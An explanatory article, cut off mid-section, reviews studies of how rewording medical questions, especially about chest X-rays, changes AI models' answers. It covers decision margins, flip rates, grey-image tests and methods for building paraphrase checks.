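# How a clinical AI should respond when rephrasing a question changes its answer

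## What it means for an answer to depend on wording

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Clinicians and patients now use them to answer medical questions. Some of these models also accept images, so a doctor can ask about a chest X-ray in ordinary words. A model's answer to the same question sometimes changes with the phrasing, even though the image and the medical facts stay the same.

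A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and its everyday name is "collapsed lung." A model appears to contradict itself if, for the same X-ray, it answers no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) uses this pair to introduce a large set of test questions about chest X-rays, and reports real cases like it. In one, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?"

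A paraphrase is a rewording that asks for the same information, and a flip is a change in the substance of the answer between two paraphrases. Some recent general-purpose models flip much less often than MedGemma 4B. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 across four prompts in different clinical documentation styles.

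### From a prompt to an answer

A model receives a prompt, made up of the question and any accompanying instructions, documents or images. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would fit next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

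Language models commonly choose the next token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. At temperature 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

For a yes/no question, researchers can directly read the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no". Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, recorded these probabilities and took the more probable answer where they needed a single one. A paraphrase feeds different tokens into the model, so it usually moves the probabilities at least a little. Whether the answer changes depends on how close the two probabilities were to begin with.

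### The decision margin

The decision margin measures that closeness. It is the score for the chosen answer minus the score for the runner-up. For yes/no questions it helps to keep the sign and always subtract the "no" score from the "yes" score, so that a positive number means yes and a negative number means no. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, convert this yes-minus-no score, here *m*, into a probability:

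$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose one wording produces a score of 0.3, which gives a 57% probability of yes, so the model answers yes. A paraphrase lowers the score by 0.5, to −0.2. The probability of yes falls to 45%, and the answer changes to no. If the score had started at 3, the same shift would have lowered it to 2.5 and the probability of yes from 95% to 92%, so the answer would still have been yes. A paraphrase changes the answer only if it shifts the score toward the other answer by more than the margin, which is the score's distance from zero.

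*Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines this quantity as log P(yes) − log P(no), with zero as the boundary between the answers. The two definitions agree because softmax uses the same divisor to compute both probabilities, and its logarithm cancels in the subtraction.

The shift of 0.5 is an invented figure, and real shifts can be larger. Sadanandan and Behzadan studied 158 cases in which rephrasing a question flipped MedGemma 4B's answer. When they cancelled the change in a single internal feature that responds to how formal a question sounds, the margin moved by 1.31 on average. They had picked these cases because the answer flipped, so an ordinary paraphrase probably moves the margin less.

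Outsiders often cannot compute the margin. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their tests in *Knowing When to Abstain* because the company does not expose the probabilities. The margin also works best when a single token settles the answer. A model that reasons at length generates thousands of tokens before it answers, and a rewording can change its reasoning at any of them.

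### Three reasons an answer can change

**Sampling variation.** The same prompt can produce different answers because the program draws tokens at random, and this happens more often when the margin between yes and no is narrow. At a temperature of 1, two runs of the same prompt disagree about 49% of the time when the yes/no score is 0.3, and about 9% of the time when it is 3.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but commercial services can still return different text for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering account from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers group requests. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round the results, a different order can give a slightly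 different total.

Current models still give different answers to identical requests. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked 14 commercial deployments to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, sending byte-identical requests five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one of the 70 prompts. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" on one run, citing a study that used ten meters, and "Not satisfied" on the next, citing other studies in the same document. Its other three runs that day returned "Cannot determine". Eight of the deployments did not accept a temperature of 0, so random sampling and rounding probably both contributed. When Suzuki ran an open model on a server set up so that batch size did not affect the output, all 700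 outputs matched exactly.

**Sensitivity to paraphrase** is the change in answers that remains after allowing for sampling variation, so measuring it requires a baseline. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about treatments, together with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. They studied framing, which is wording that suggests an expected answer, by comparing questions such as "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?" As a baseline, they also asked each model the positive version twice. Answers pointed the same way 76.2% of the time when the question was identical and 72.0% of the time when the framings were opposite, so framing accounts for only about four of the 28 points of disagreement. Some of the rest may come from errors by the separate AI model that judged which way each answer pointed.

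An answer can be stable when a prompt is repeated and still depend on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes two similar prompts for picking out important genes. Each gave highly stable results when repeated, but the results differed between the prompts. This can happen when the decision margin changes sign between wordings. Under greedy decoding, a wording with a margin of 0.3 yields yes every time and one with a margin of −0.2 yields no every time, so repeating either prompt would not reveal the sensitivity to wording.

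An answer can change because the rewording asks a different question. The two gene prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been appropriate. A clearer medical example is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?", where a yes to one question means a no to the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. The AI model that applied this test rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation.

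Reviewers can miss subtler differences in meaning. Yun and colleagues simplified questions for lay readers, changing "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" to "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" A physician helped review the simplified terms. But uterine carcinosarcoma is a rare and aggressive kind of womb cancer, and a good doctor might well answer the two questions differently.

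Even the two questions in the opening pair may differ in meaning. Doctors also use "collapse" for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and one of the flips *PSF-Med* records is between "atelectasis" and "lung collapse". A model that interprets "collapsed lung" as atelectasis could correctly answer yes to the question about a collapsed lung and no to the one about pneumothorax.

### Calibration, abstention, coverage and AUROC

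Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident if only 70 are. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about a particular patient. Sadanandan and Behzadan's entropy paper opens with a model that wrongly reports fluid around the lung with 94% confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in six of every hundred answers given at that confidence.

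Abstention means declining to answer, with or without passing the case to a clinician. For example, a system abstains if it replies that it cannot tell whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for errors and rejections. Machcha and colleagues test for abstention by adding an "abstain" option to multiple-choice medical questions and counting how often models choose it.

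Coverage is the share of questions a system answers when it is allowed to abstain. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a specially trained version of MedGemma 4B on 861 questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It got 8.6% wrong when it answered every question. When it skipped the fifth it was least sure about, for 80% coverage, it got 3.3% of the rest wrong. These rates imply that the roughly 172 skipped questions included about 50 it had answered wrongly and about 120 it had answered correctly.

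In the same experiment, an uncertainty score predicted which answers would flip with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82. This means that if one question whose answer flips and one whose answer holds are picked at random, the score is higher for the one that flips about 82% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Where the rewording happens

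Sometimes the system rewords the question before answering. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this by mapping each question to a fixed template, so that "Big heart?" became "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?" The model then receives the same prompt whenever users ask about the same finding. That makes the answers more consistent, but it does not show whether the template's wording produces the right answer. The 12% of questions that matched none of the 14 listed findings went through unchanged. A system can instead give the model several wordings and compare the answers before showing the user any of them.

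In other cases the user rewords the question within one conversation. The earlier question and answer are then normally still in the context window, the text a model can process at once, so the model has access to both versions. But asking again also signals doubt. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested rewordings on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, but each one followed a phrase such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong," so a changed answer could have come from the new wording or from the pressure.

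Evidence on whether conversation helps is mixed. Yun and colleagues found that framing lowered agreement by 7.7 points in conversations and by 3.0 points in single questions. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models from 2025 and earlier the same series of prompts, either as one conversation or as separate messages. They rated 5.2% of the conversations unsafe, compared with 14.7% of the sets of separate messages. The two results are compatible because the first study measured consistency and the second measured safety. Most of the serious failures in the cancer study involved writing promotional copy, and a model may well respond more cautiously to that request after several turns of medical discussion.

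The hardest case is when two users word the same question differently in separate sessions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that a model cannot draw on previous sessions through its context window. Some assistants now keep memory across sessions, but one patient's questions should not appear in another patient's chat. Each user gets one fluent answer and has no reason to suspect that the other got the opposite. The model cannot detect the conflict either, unless the system generates other wordings within the session as a check.

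### Possible responses, and what is at stake

A system that finds its answer depends on wording can simply answer, or it can hedge, saying that a pneumothorax looks unlikely but that the image leaves some doubt. It can ask what the user meant, for instance whether "collapsed lung" refers to pneumothorax or atelectasis. It can give an instability report, saying that the answer was no under one wording and yes under another. It can also abstain. Some of these responses combine easily. For example, the system can give an instability report and refer the user to a radiologist.

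A wrong medical answer can steer someone away from treatment that works. Kouzy and colleagues compared cancer questions that leaned towards the evidence with questions that leaned against it, such as one that presumes mastectomy is ineffective. The share of unsafe conversations was 5.1% for the first group and 14.4% for the second. The gap is large, though the exact rates are uncertain because the AI judge's overall rating matched the human one in only 72.7% of pilot conversations.

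A missing answer can do harm too. *IatroBench* (2026), a study of what medical models leave out, cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, which found that 76.6% of the clinical errors were omissions. Automated scoring can miss most of this harm. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), an AI judge in the IatroBench tests found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful.

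The harm from an abstention depends on who is asking. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose that when their system abstains on an X-ray, the image should go to a second reader or be read as usual without the system's help. In a hospital, this may mean little more than a delay. Someone asking about chest pain at home late at night may have nobody else to ask.

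## How often medical models change their answers

Reported flip rates on medical questions range from about 3% to 73%. Researchers have tested different models and made different edits, from swapping one synonym to reordering the answer options. They also count flips in different ways, and some do not check how often the answer changes when the same question is repeated word for word.

### Questions about treatments

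Yun and colleagues did make that check in their April 2026 study of framing. They took the treatment and condition from each of 368 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, and put them into matched templates, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Together with a smaller set in plain language, this produced 6,614 pairs of questions. The eight models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller open models. Every model received the abstracts of the relevant trials with each question, so both versions came with the same evidence.

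A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each answer by whether it said the medical outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had the same label. Answers agreed 72.0% of the time when the question was framed in opposite ways and 76.2% of the time when the identical question was repeated, so most of the disagreement occurred even without rewording.

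The remaining gap is small but probably real. In all eight models, paired answers agreed less often when the questions had opposite framings, and the odds of agreement fell by about a fifth overall. The largest effect came from asking "How effective is X for Y?" and then "How ineffective is X for Y?" The paired answers used similar language and cited similar trials whether or not the framing changed, so comparing only their text would probably have missed the effect.

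The study counts some pairs of answers as disagreements even though they don't contradict each other. An answer labeled "same" and one labeled "uncertain" count as a disagreement, just as "higher" and "lower" would, though a patient might not notice much difference between the first two. The overall rates combine mild and serious disagreements, so they do not mean that a quarter of patients would get opposite advice.

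Framing lowered agreement more in conversations (7.7 points) than in single questions (3.0 points). In each four-turn conversation, the user asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe (or dangerous), and finally thanked the model and announced a decision. The gap generally grew with each turn, except with GPT-5.1 and one version of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1.

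These later turns are closer to persuasion than to rewording. The last one attributes to the model a recommendation it may never have made. A good doctor would speak differently to a patient who is about to refuse treatment, but should still give the same account of which treatment the trial evidence favors.

Plain language did not make framing effects worse. Opposite framings lowered agreement by 3.6 points in plain questions and by 4.6 points in technical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yun and colleagues compared positive with negative questions within each style, but they did not report whether a technical question and its plain version led to the same answer. They also gave the models the same trial abstracts for both styles. A product that searches for its own evidence might find different studies for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma", which could add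 another source of disagreement.

### Questions about chest X-rays

Yes/no questions are easier to score, because every flip is a contradiction. PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan's chest X-ray benchmark, has 26,850 questions, most of them yes/no, and 92,856 paraphrases. The X-rays come from hospitals in the US, Spain and Vietnam. The April 2026 version of the paper reports flip rates from 3% to 37% for what it counts as nine models. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the open models with greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause those models' flips.

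A version of MedGemma 4B with extra training had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and RadFM, a radiology model from 2023, had the highest, 36.8%. The standard MedGemma 4B changed its answer on 6.7% of paraphrases for the American X-rays and about 13% for the Spanish and Vietnamese ones. The larger MedGemma 27B did so more often than the standard 4B on the American and Spanish X-rays and about as often on the Vietnamese ones.

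These figures are the percentage of paraphrases that flipped the answer. The percentage of questions with at least one flip is higher because each question has several paraphrases. For MedGemma 4B on the Spanish X-rays, the paper gives 13.1% in its main results and 42.4% in a later experiment that appears to count questions rather than paraphrases.

The rates also exclude the 3% to 9% of responses that the software could not classify as yes or no, many of which were hedges such as "possibly". If a doctor rephrases a question and the answer changes from "no" to "possibly", the doctor may well act differently, but PSF-Med does not count this as a flip.

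How often the answer flipped depended on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", caused a flip in 6–8% of cases. Changing the sentence structure did so in 10–15%. Small changes in how the question asks about a finding, such as asking whether there is "any sign of" it or whether a reader can identify it, instead of simply whether it is there, had the highest rate, at 25–35%. The collapsed-lung pair that introduces the benchmark is a synonym swap, the kind least likely to cause a flip.

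Some flips in the high group may be defensible. "Any sign of pneumonia" arguably sets a lower bar than "pneumonia", and a radiologist looking at a faint shadow could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second. The AI judge that screened the paraphrases may not have considered such borderline cases.

### Stable answers from models that ignore the image

A model could avoid flips by giving the same answer whatever the X-ray shows. To test for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. MedGemma 27B kept the same answer on 85.0% of 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, and MedGemma 4B did so on 66.4%. They also swapped in another patient's X-ray, which changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's.

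The larger model seems to rely less on the image. It also flipped less often on these questions, at 9.4% against 18.2% for the smaller model. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of its consistency may come from the text of the question, and they suggest a tension between consistency and using the image.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weak because it comes from three models, and one of them, CheXagent, does not fit the pattern. CheXagent flipped most often, at 28.1%, yet kept more of its answers on a grey image than MedGemma 4B did. The paper's main results also reverse the order of the two MedGemma models on the American X-rays, where the smaller one was more stable.

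The grey-image test also has a weakness. A careful model would answer that a grey rectangle shows no pneumothorax, which matches its correct answer for every patient without one. Some of the 85.0% may therefore come from patients who had no pneumothorax.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested SlideChat, a pathology model that answers questions about microscope slides of tissue. SlideChat got 74.82% of 1,227 multiple-choice questions right with the slides and 74.41% without them. The language model SlideChat is built on got only 43.52% right without slides. SlideChat had apparently learned from its training data which answers tend to be correct, and it hardly used the slides.

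Zhang and colleagues also found that rephrasing questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers from SlideChat and three other systems. SlideChat was the most stable. A hospital that chose a system by its accuracy and how rarely its answers changed could therefore have picked one that barely uses the tissue image.

None of the four systems became measurably less accurate when the questions were paraphrased, but changes in individual answers can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a paraphrase changes 15 answers. If five go from right to wrong, five from wrong to right and five from one wrong option to another, the score is still 60. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect that 15 patients would have received a different answer.

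Edits outside the question also affected the models' answers. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the sentence introducing the task, even SlideChat changed a quarter of its answers. Adding one line that gave another system, Qwen3-VL, a persona shifted its accuracy.

### A feature linked to formal wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan have partly explained why rewording a question changes MedGemma 4B's answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They applied it to 158 clear flips, at a layer halfway through the model, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between the original question and the paraphrase. Feature 3818 appeared repeatedly among them.

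Changing the wording while keeping the image the same changed how strongly the feature activated. "Is cardiomegaly present?" activated it at 312, and "Big heart?" at 23. The word "evidence" did not explain the pattern, since "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" scored 342 and "Any evidence of X here?" only 68. The feature seems to respond to how formal the question sounds. The model is more likely to answer no when the feature is active and yes when it is inactive.

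If the pattern holds in practice, a radiologist who writes formally would tend to get the answer "no" more often than a patient who asks casually about the same image. This bias would be harder to notice than random changes, because each person would get consistent answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether the feature causes flips by removing the change in its activity that the paraphrase had caused. This restored 45% of the lost decision margin on average and reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Switching the feature off for all questions, not just those that had flipped, lowered the flip rate on the American X-rays from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect.

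So the feature is one cause among several. Adding a fixed question template lowered the flip rate further, to 9.2%, but more than half of the original flips remained. The analysis covers only one layer of one small model, and other models may behave differently.

### Tone, typing errors and the order of options

Patients' messages vary in tone and typing as well as vocabulary. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some edits changed the tone by adding hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" or colourful words such as "wow" and "really". Others added typing errors or extra spaces, or changed the capitalisation. Four models, all now old, answered the messages: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

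The smaller Llama 3 model then checked every answer, including its own, for three recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, some recommendations changed even when the message did not. Gourabathina and colleagues measured those changes and subtracted them, so the table gives only the extra changes, in percentage points.

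| Edit | Manage at home | Come in | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The rows for tone are the hardest to interpret. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is giving less certain information than one who says they have it, so a different recommendation could be right. Spaces and capitals contain no information about the illness, but they still changed the advice about managing at home by 5 to 6 points more than repetition did.

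The changed answers tended to recommend less care. Across all the edits, which also included swapping or removing the patient's gender, the models switched to recommending home management about 5 percentage points more often than when the same question was repeated. For patients who needed more care according to clinicians, the increase was about 4 points. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that their results show the models are brittle, and that a given edit will not reliably push advice in one direction.

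In their results, overall accuracy did not change for the patients' messages, but edits of the same kind lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points on 1,333 exam-style cases. Rewording can therefore make a model less accurate as well as less consistent, so the pathology result does not hold everywhere.

The highest flip rates come from reordering the answer options without changing the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested this on MedGemma with 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model changed its answer to 59.1% of questions on average, and to 72.9% when every option shifted by the same number of places. Choosing at random each time would change 75% of answers.

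Shuffling the answer options lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy by as much as 27.4 points, from 47.6% to around 20%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model would do this badly if it kept choosing the letter that used to be correct. In one example, the model correctly answered B to a question about arteries, then answered B again after the shuffle, when B was a different artery.

Part of the problem comes from how the model writes its answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the option letter with the highest probability instead of the written answer, the bias toward particular option positions nearly disappeared and accuracy rose to 51.8%. Reordering options is different from paraphrasing, and it matters more for software that asks a model to pick from a list of possible diagnoses than for patients, who seldom send a model a list of choices.

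### Newer models

Most of these studies tested models that have since been replaced. SAIL Lab, the University of New Haven group behind PSF-Med, keeps a public leaderboard that includes some newer ones. In August 2026 the lab tested five general-purpose models on the 500 hardest questions from each of the three sets of X-rays. The rates are shares of question pairs.

| Model | Setting | Pairs that flipped | 95% interval |
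|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | low reasoning | 5.7% | 5.1–6.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | low reasoning | 5.9% | 5.4–6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | thinking off | 8.4% | 7.7–9.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | adaptive thinking | 9.5% | 8.8–10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low reasoning | 9.7% | 9.0–10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | default | 11.1% | 10.4–11.9% |

More capable models were not clearly more stable. GPT-5-mini changed its answers less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and letting Claude Opus 5 reason before answering did not make it more stable. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because it was also used to judge which paraphrases were equivalent.

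These rates probably overstate how often the models flip on ordinary questions. In the April paper, the most models flipped on the hardest questions. This may partly explain why *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* found near-perfect agreement for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 across four prompt styles. The leaderboard also doesn't show how often models flip when the identical question is repeated. Commercial models often change their answers to identical requests, as Suzuki found with blood glucose meters, so the paraphrase may not have caused some of these flips.

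The figures have also changed considerably between versions of the benchmark. RadFM's rate on the American X-rays was 36.8% in the April paper and is 13.7% on the leaderboard, which uses a smaller set of yes/no questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 22.8% to 5.2% on the hardest American questions. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one changes its answers less often than the other.

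*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a non-medical test from November 2026, covers more recent models. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

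Some of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The variants can also change the objects or the layout, so they are not pure paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

The result is still relevant to medicine. Even the strongest models of late 2026 could not answer easy questions correctly every time, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Reading an X-ray is also a visual task, though a specialised one.

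### Comparison with people

Doctors' answers can also depend on how a case is presented, so a model's flip rate is more informative when compared with a human one. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) attempted this comparison. They made 800 versions of 200 cases. Some changed the tone or the patient's gender, and others turned a written case into an AI-generated conversation or a summary of one. Four older models, including GPT-4, answered the three questions about home management, visits and resources. So did 36 medical students, who are described in the paper as clinicians. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

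The paper reports that changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the humans, while the AI-written conversations and summaries affected the humans more. Both findings depend heavily on which measure is used.

For tone and gender, the measure was mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the edited one:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

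Here *a* is the answer to the original and *b* the answer to the edited version. A high value is meant to indicate stable decisions, but the value is always low when nearly every case gets the same answer, even if those answers never change. For example, a model that recommends home management in 5% of cases and never changes its answers would score 0.29 bits, about the same as a person who recommends it half the time and changes one answer in five (0.28 bits). The models in this study almost never recommended home management and almost always recommended extra resources. Their low scores could therefore come from uniform answers, so they are weak evidence of sensitivity to tone.

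For the conversations and summaries, the measure was the share of answers that changed, which has the opposite bias. A model that nearly always answers no will rarely change its answer, so it looks stable. The students' answers changed about 20% more than the models' did, and with summaries the students recommended home management over 30% more often. Some of the changes in their answers came from comparing different students, who often disagreed about the same text. Others may have been justified, since the AI-written versions could have left out or played down symptoms.

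The comparison therefore does not show whether people or models are more sensitive to wording. A fairer test would give each doctor two differently worded versions of a case some weeks apart, and compare how often their answers change with how often they change when the wording stays the same.

These studies all rely on edits made by researchers or other models, but Bean, Payne and colleagues studied real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used a different source. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that the chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

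The study does not provide a flip rate, because the participants' messages differed in both content and wording. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes generated misleading information. If two people have a severe headache and a stiff neck but only one mentions the stiff neck, the model may be right to give them different advice based on what each wrote. A paraphrase test would not reveal that users omit or misstate information, because it keeps the information the same.

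## How to check whether an answer depends on wording

A paraphrase check has five steps: writing several paraphrases of a question, confirming that they mean the same thing, putting each one to the model in a fresh conversation, grouping the answers by clinical meaning, and measuring how much the answers disagree. Developers can run the check on test questions before release, and a finished product can run it on a live question before showing the user an answer.

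### Writing the paraphrases

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for a set number of rewordings in a single request. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 write five or six rewordings of each of their chest X-ray questions, varying the vocabulary, sentence structure, negation, scope and level of detail. Changing the scope or level of detail can easily change the question's meaning, and an average of only 3.5 paraphrases per question passed their screening.

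The paraphrases should differ in the ways that real users' questions differ. MedGemma 4B's answers depended partly on how formal a question sounded, so a set of formal, complete sentences could miss flips that a terse question like "Big heart?" would cause. Real messages from patients and doctors are a good source of other styles.

A model can also remove an ambiguity when it rewrites a question. Suppose a user asks about a "collapsed lung" and the model turns every version into a question about pneumothorax. The answers may all agree even though the user meant atelectasis. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) measured this effect on ambiguous questions about images, using the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its method edits a question without interpreting it and measures how much the answers vary. When a language model paraphrased the questions instead, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity fell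 from 0.708 to 0.637. Measured uncertainty also fell below its level with no rewording.

### Confirming that they ask the same thing

The standard test for whether two statements mean the same thing is two-way entailment, which requires each statement to be true whenever the other is. Questions are neither true nor false, so two yes/no questions pass the test if they have the same correct answer for every possible patient or image. A single counterexample is enough to reject a paraphrase, so in practice the test is a search for one.

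"Is pneumonia present?" and "Can you rule out pneumonia?" fail this test on any clear X-ray of healthy lungs, because the answer to the first is "no" and the answer to the second is "yes". Reversing the second answer doesn't always work. If the image is blurred, a careful radiologist might answer "I can't tell" to the first question and "no" to the second, and reversing that "no" would turn it into a finding of pneumonia.

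Some rewordings add a symptom. "I've had a cough for three weeks" might become "I've been coughing up phlegm for three weeks", which sounds natural but describes a different patient. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) contains an unintended example from a school science test. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. A model's longer version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion", which could steer the reader towards the two options that mention enzymes and away from saliva.

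A lay term can be broader than the technical one. Many people call aspirin a blood thinner, but doctors don't class it as an anticoagulant. So "I take an anticoagulant" entails "I take a blood thinner", but not the reverse. Advice about stopping "my blood thinner" before an operation may therefore differ from advice about stopping "my anticoagulant".

Technical terms can be similar without meaning the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan mention that a model might answer "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" differently about the same faint shadow. Radiologists generally call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 cm across and a mass if it is larger. Answering yes to "Could this be" also requires less certainty than answering yes to "Is there".

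If a question has several possible readings, the test needs to allow for all of them. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a rewording as meaning-preserving if it leaves the probability of each interpretation almost unchanged. Suppose 90% of people who ask about a "collapsed lung" mean pneumothorax and 10% mean atelectasis. Replacing the phrase with "pneumothorax" raises the probability of the first reading from 90% to 100%. Whether that counts as "almost unchanged" depends on how much harm the checker thinks dropping the atelectasis reading could cause.

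For large sets of questions, another model usually applies the test. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-5-mini judge each pair against a rubric with ten categories. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). Two judges can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both treat a lay term as an exact synonym. The judges disagreed on 8.4% of pairs, which is higher than MedGemma 4B's 6.7% flip rate on the American X-rays, so some recorded flips could be correct answers to questions that differed in meaning.

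Clinicians can catch subtler differences, but their time is expensive. Sadanandan and Behzadan, whose single-pass entropy study reused these paraphrases, relied on a clinician audit of a sample of the question bank. Only 28 of their 861 questions had a rewording that someone had reviewed individually. One way to limit the expense is to have clinicians review every pair that produces a flip, plus a random sample of the rest. Reviewing the flipped pairs shows which flips are false alarms, and reviewing the sample shows how often the model judge accepts a rewording that changes the question.

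The random sample matters because a stable answer can also be wrong. The entropy study used fixed rules to flag 857 of 4,251 rewordings as changing the type of question or reversing it. Excluding them reduced the number of questions with a flip only from 114 to 104. If all 857 had reversed the correct answer, a model that understood them would have changed its answer much more often, so either the rules flagged too many rewordings or the model often missed the change.

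### Answering each wording separately

Each paraphrase should start a new conversation with no memory of the others, so that an earlier answer can't influence a later one. The image, instructions, model version and settings should stay the same.

When a product searches for evidence, testers also need to decide whether to give it the same documents for every wording or let it search again each time. Using the same documents tests only the model, while searching again tests what users would experience, including any differences in the documents the product finds.

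The checker should also give the model each wording several times, unless the server is set up to return identical output. With only one run per wording, sampling variation can look like an effect of wording. Yun and colleagues repeated their treatment questions for this reason.

### Grouping the answers by clinical meaning

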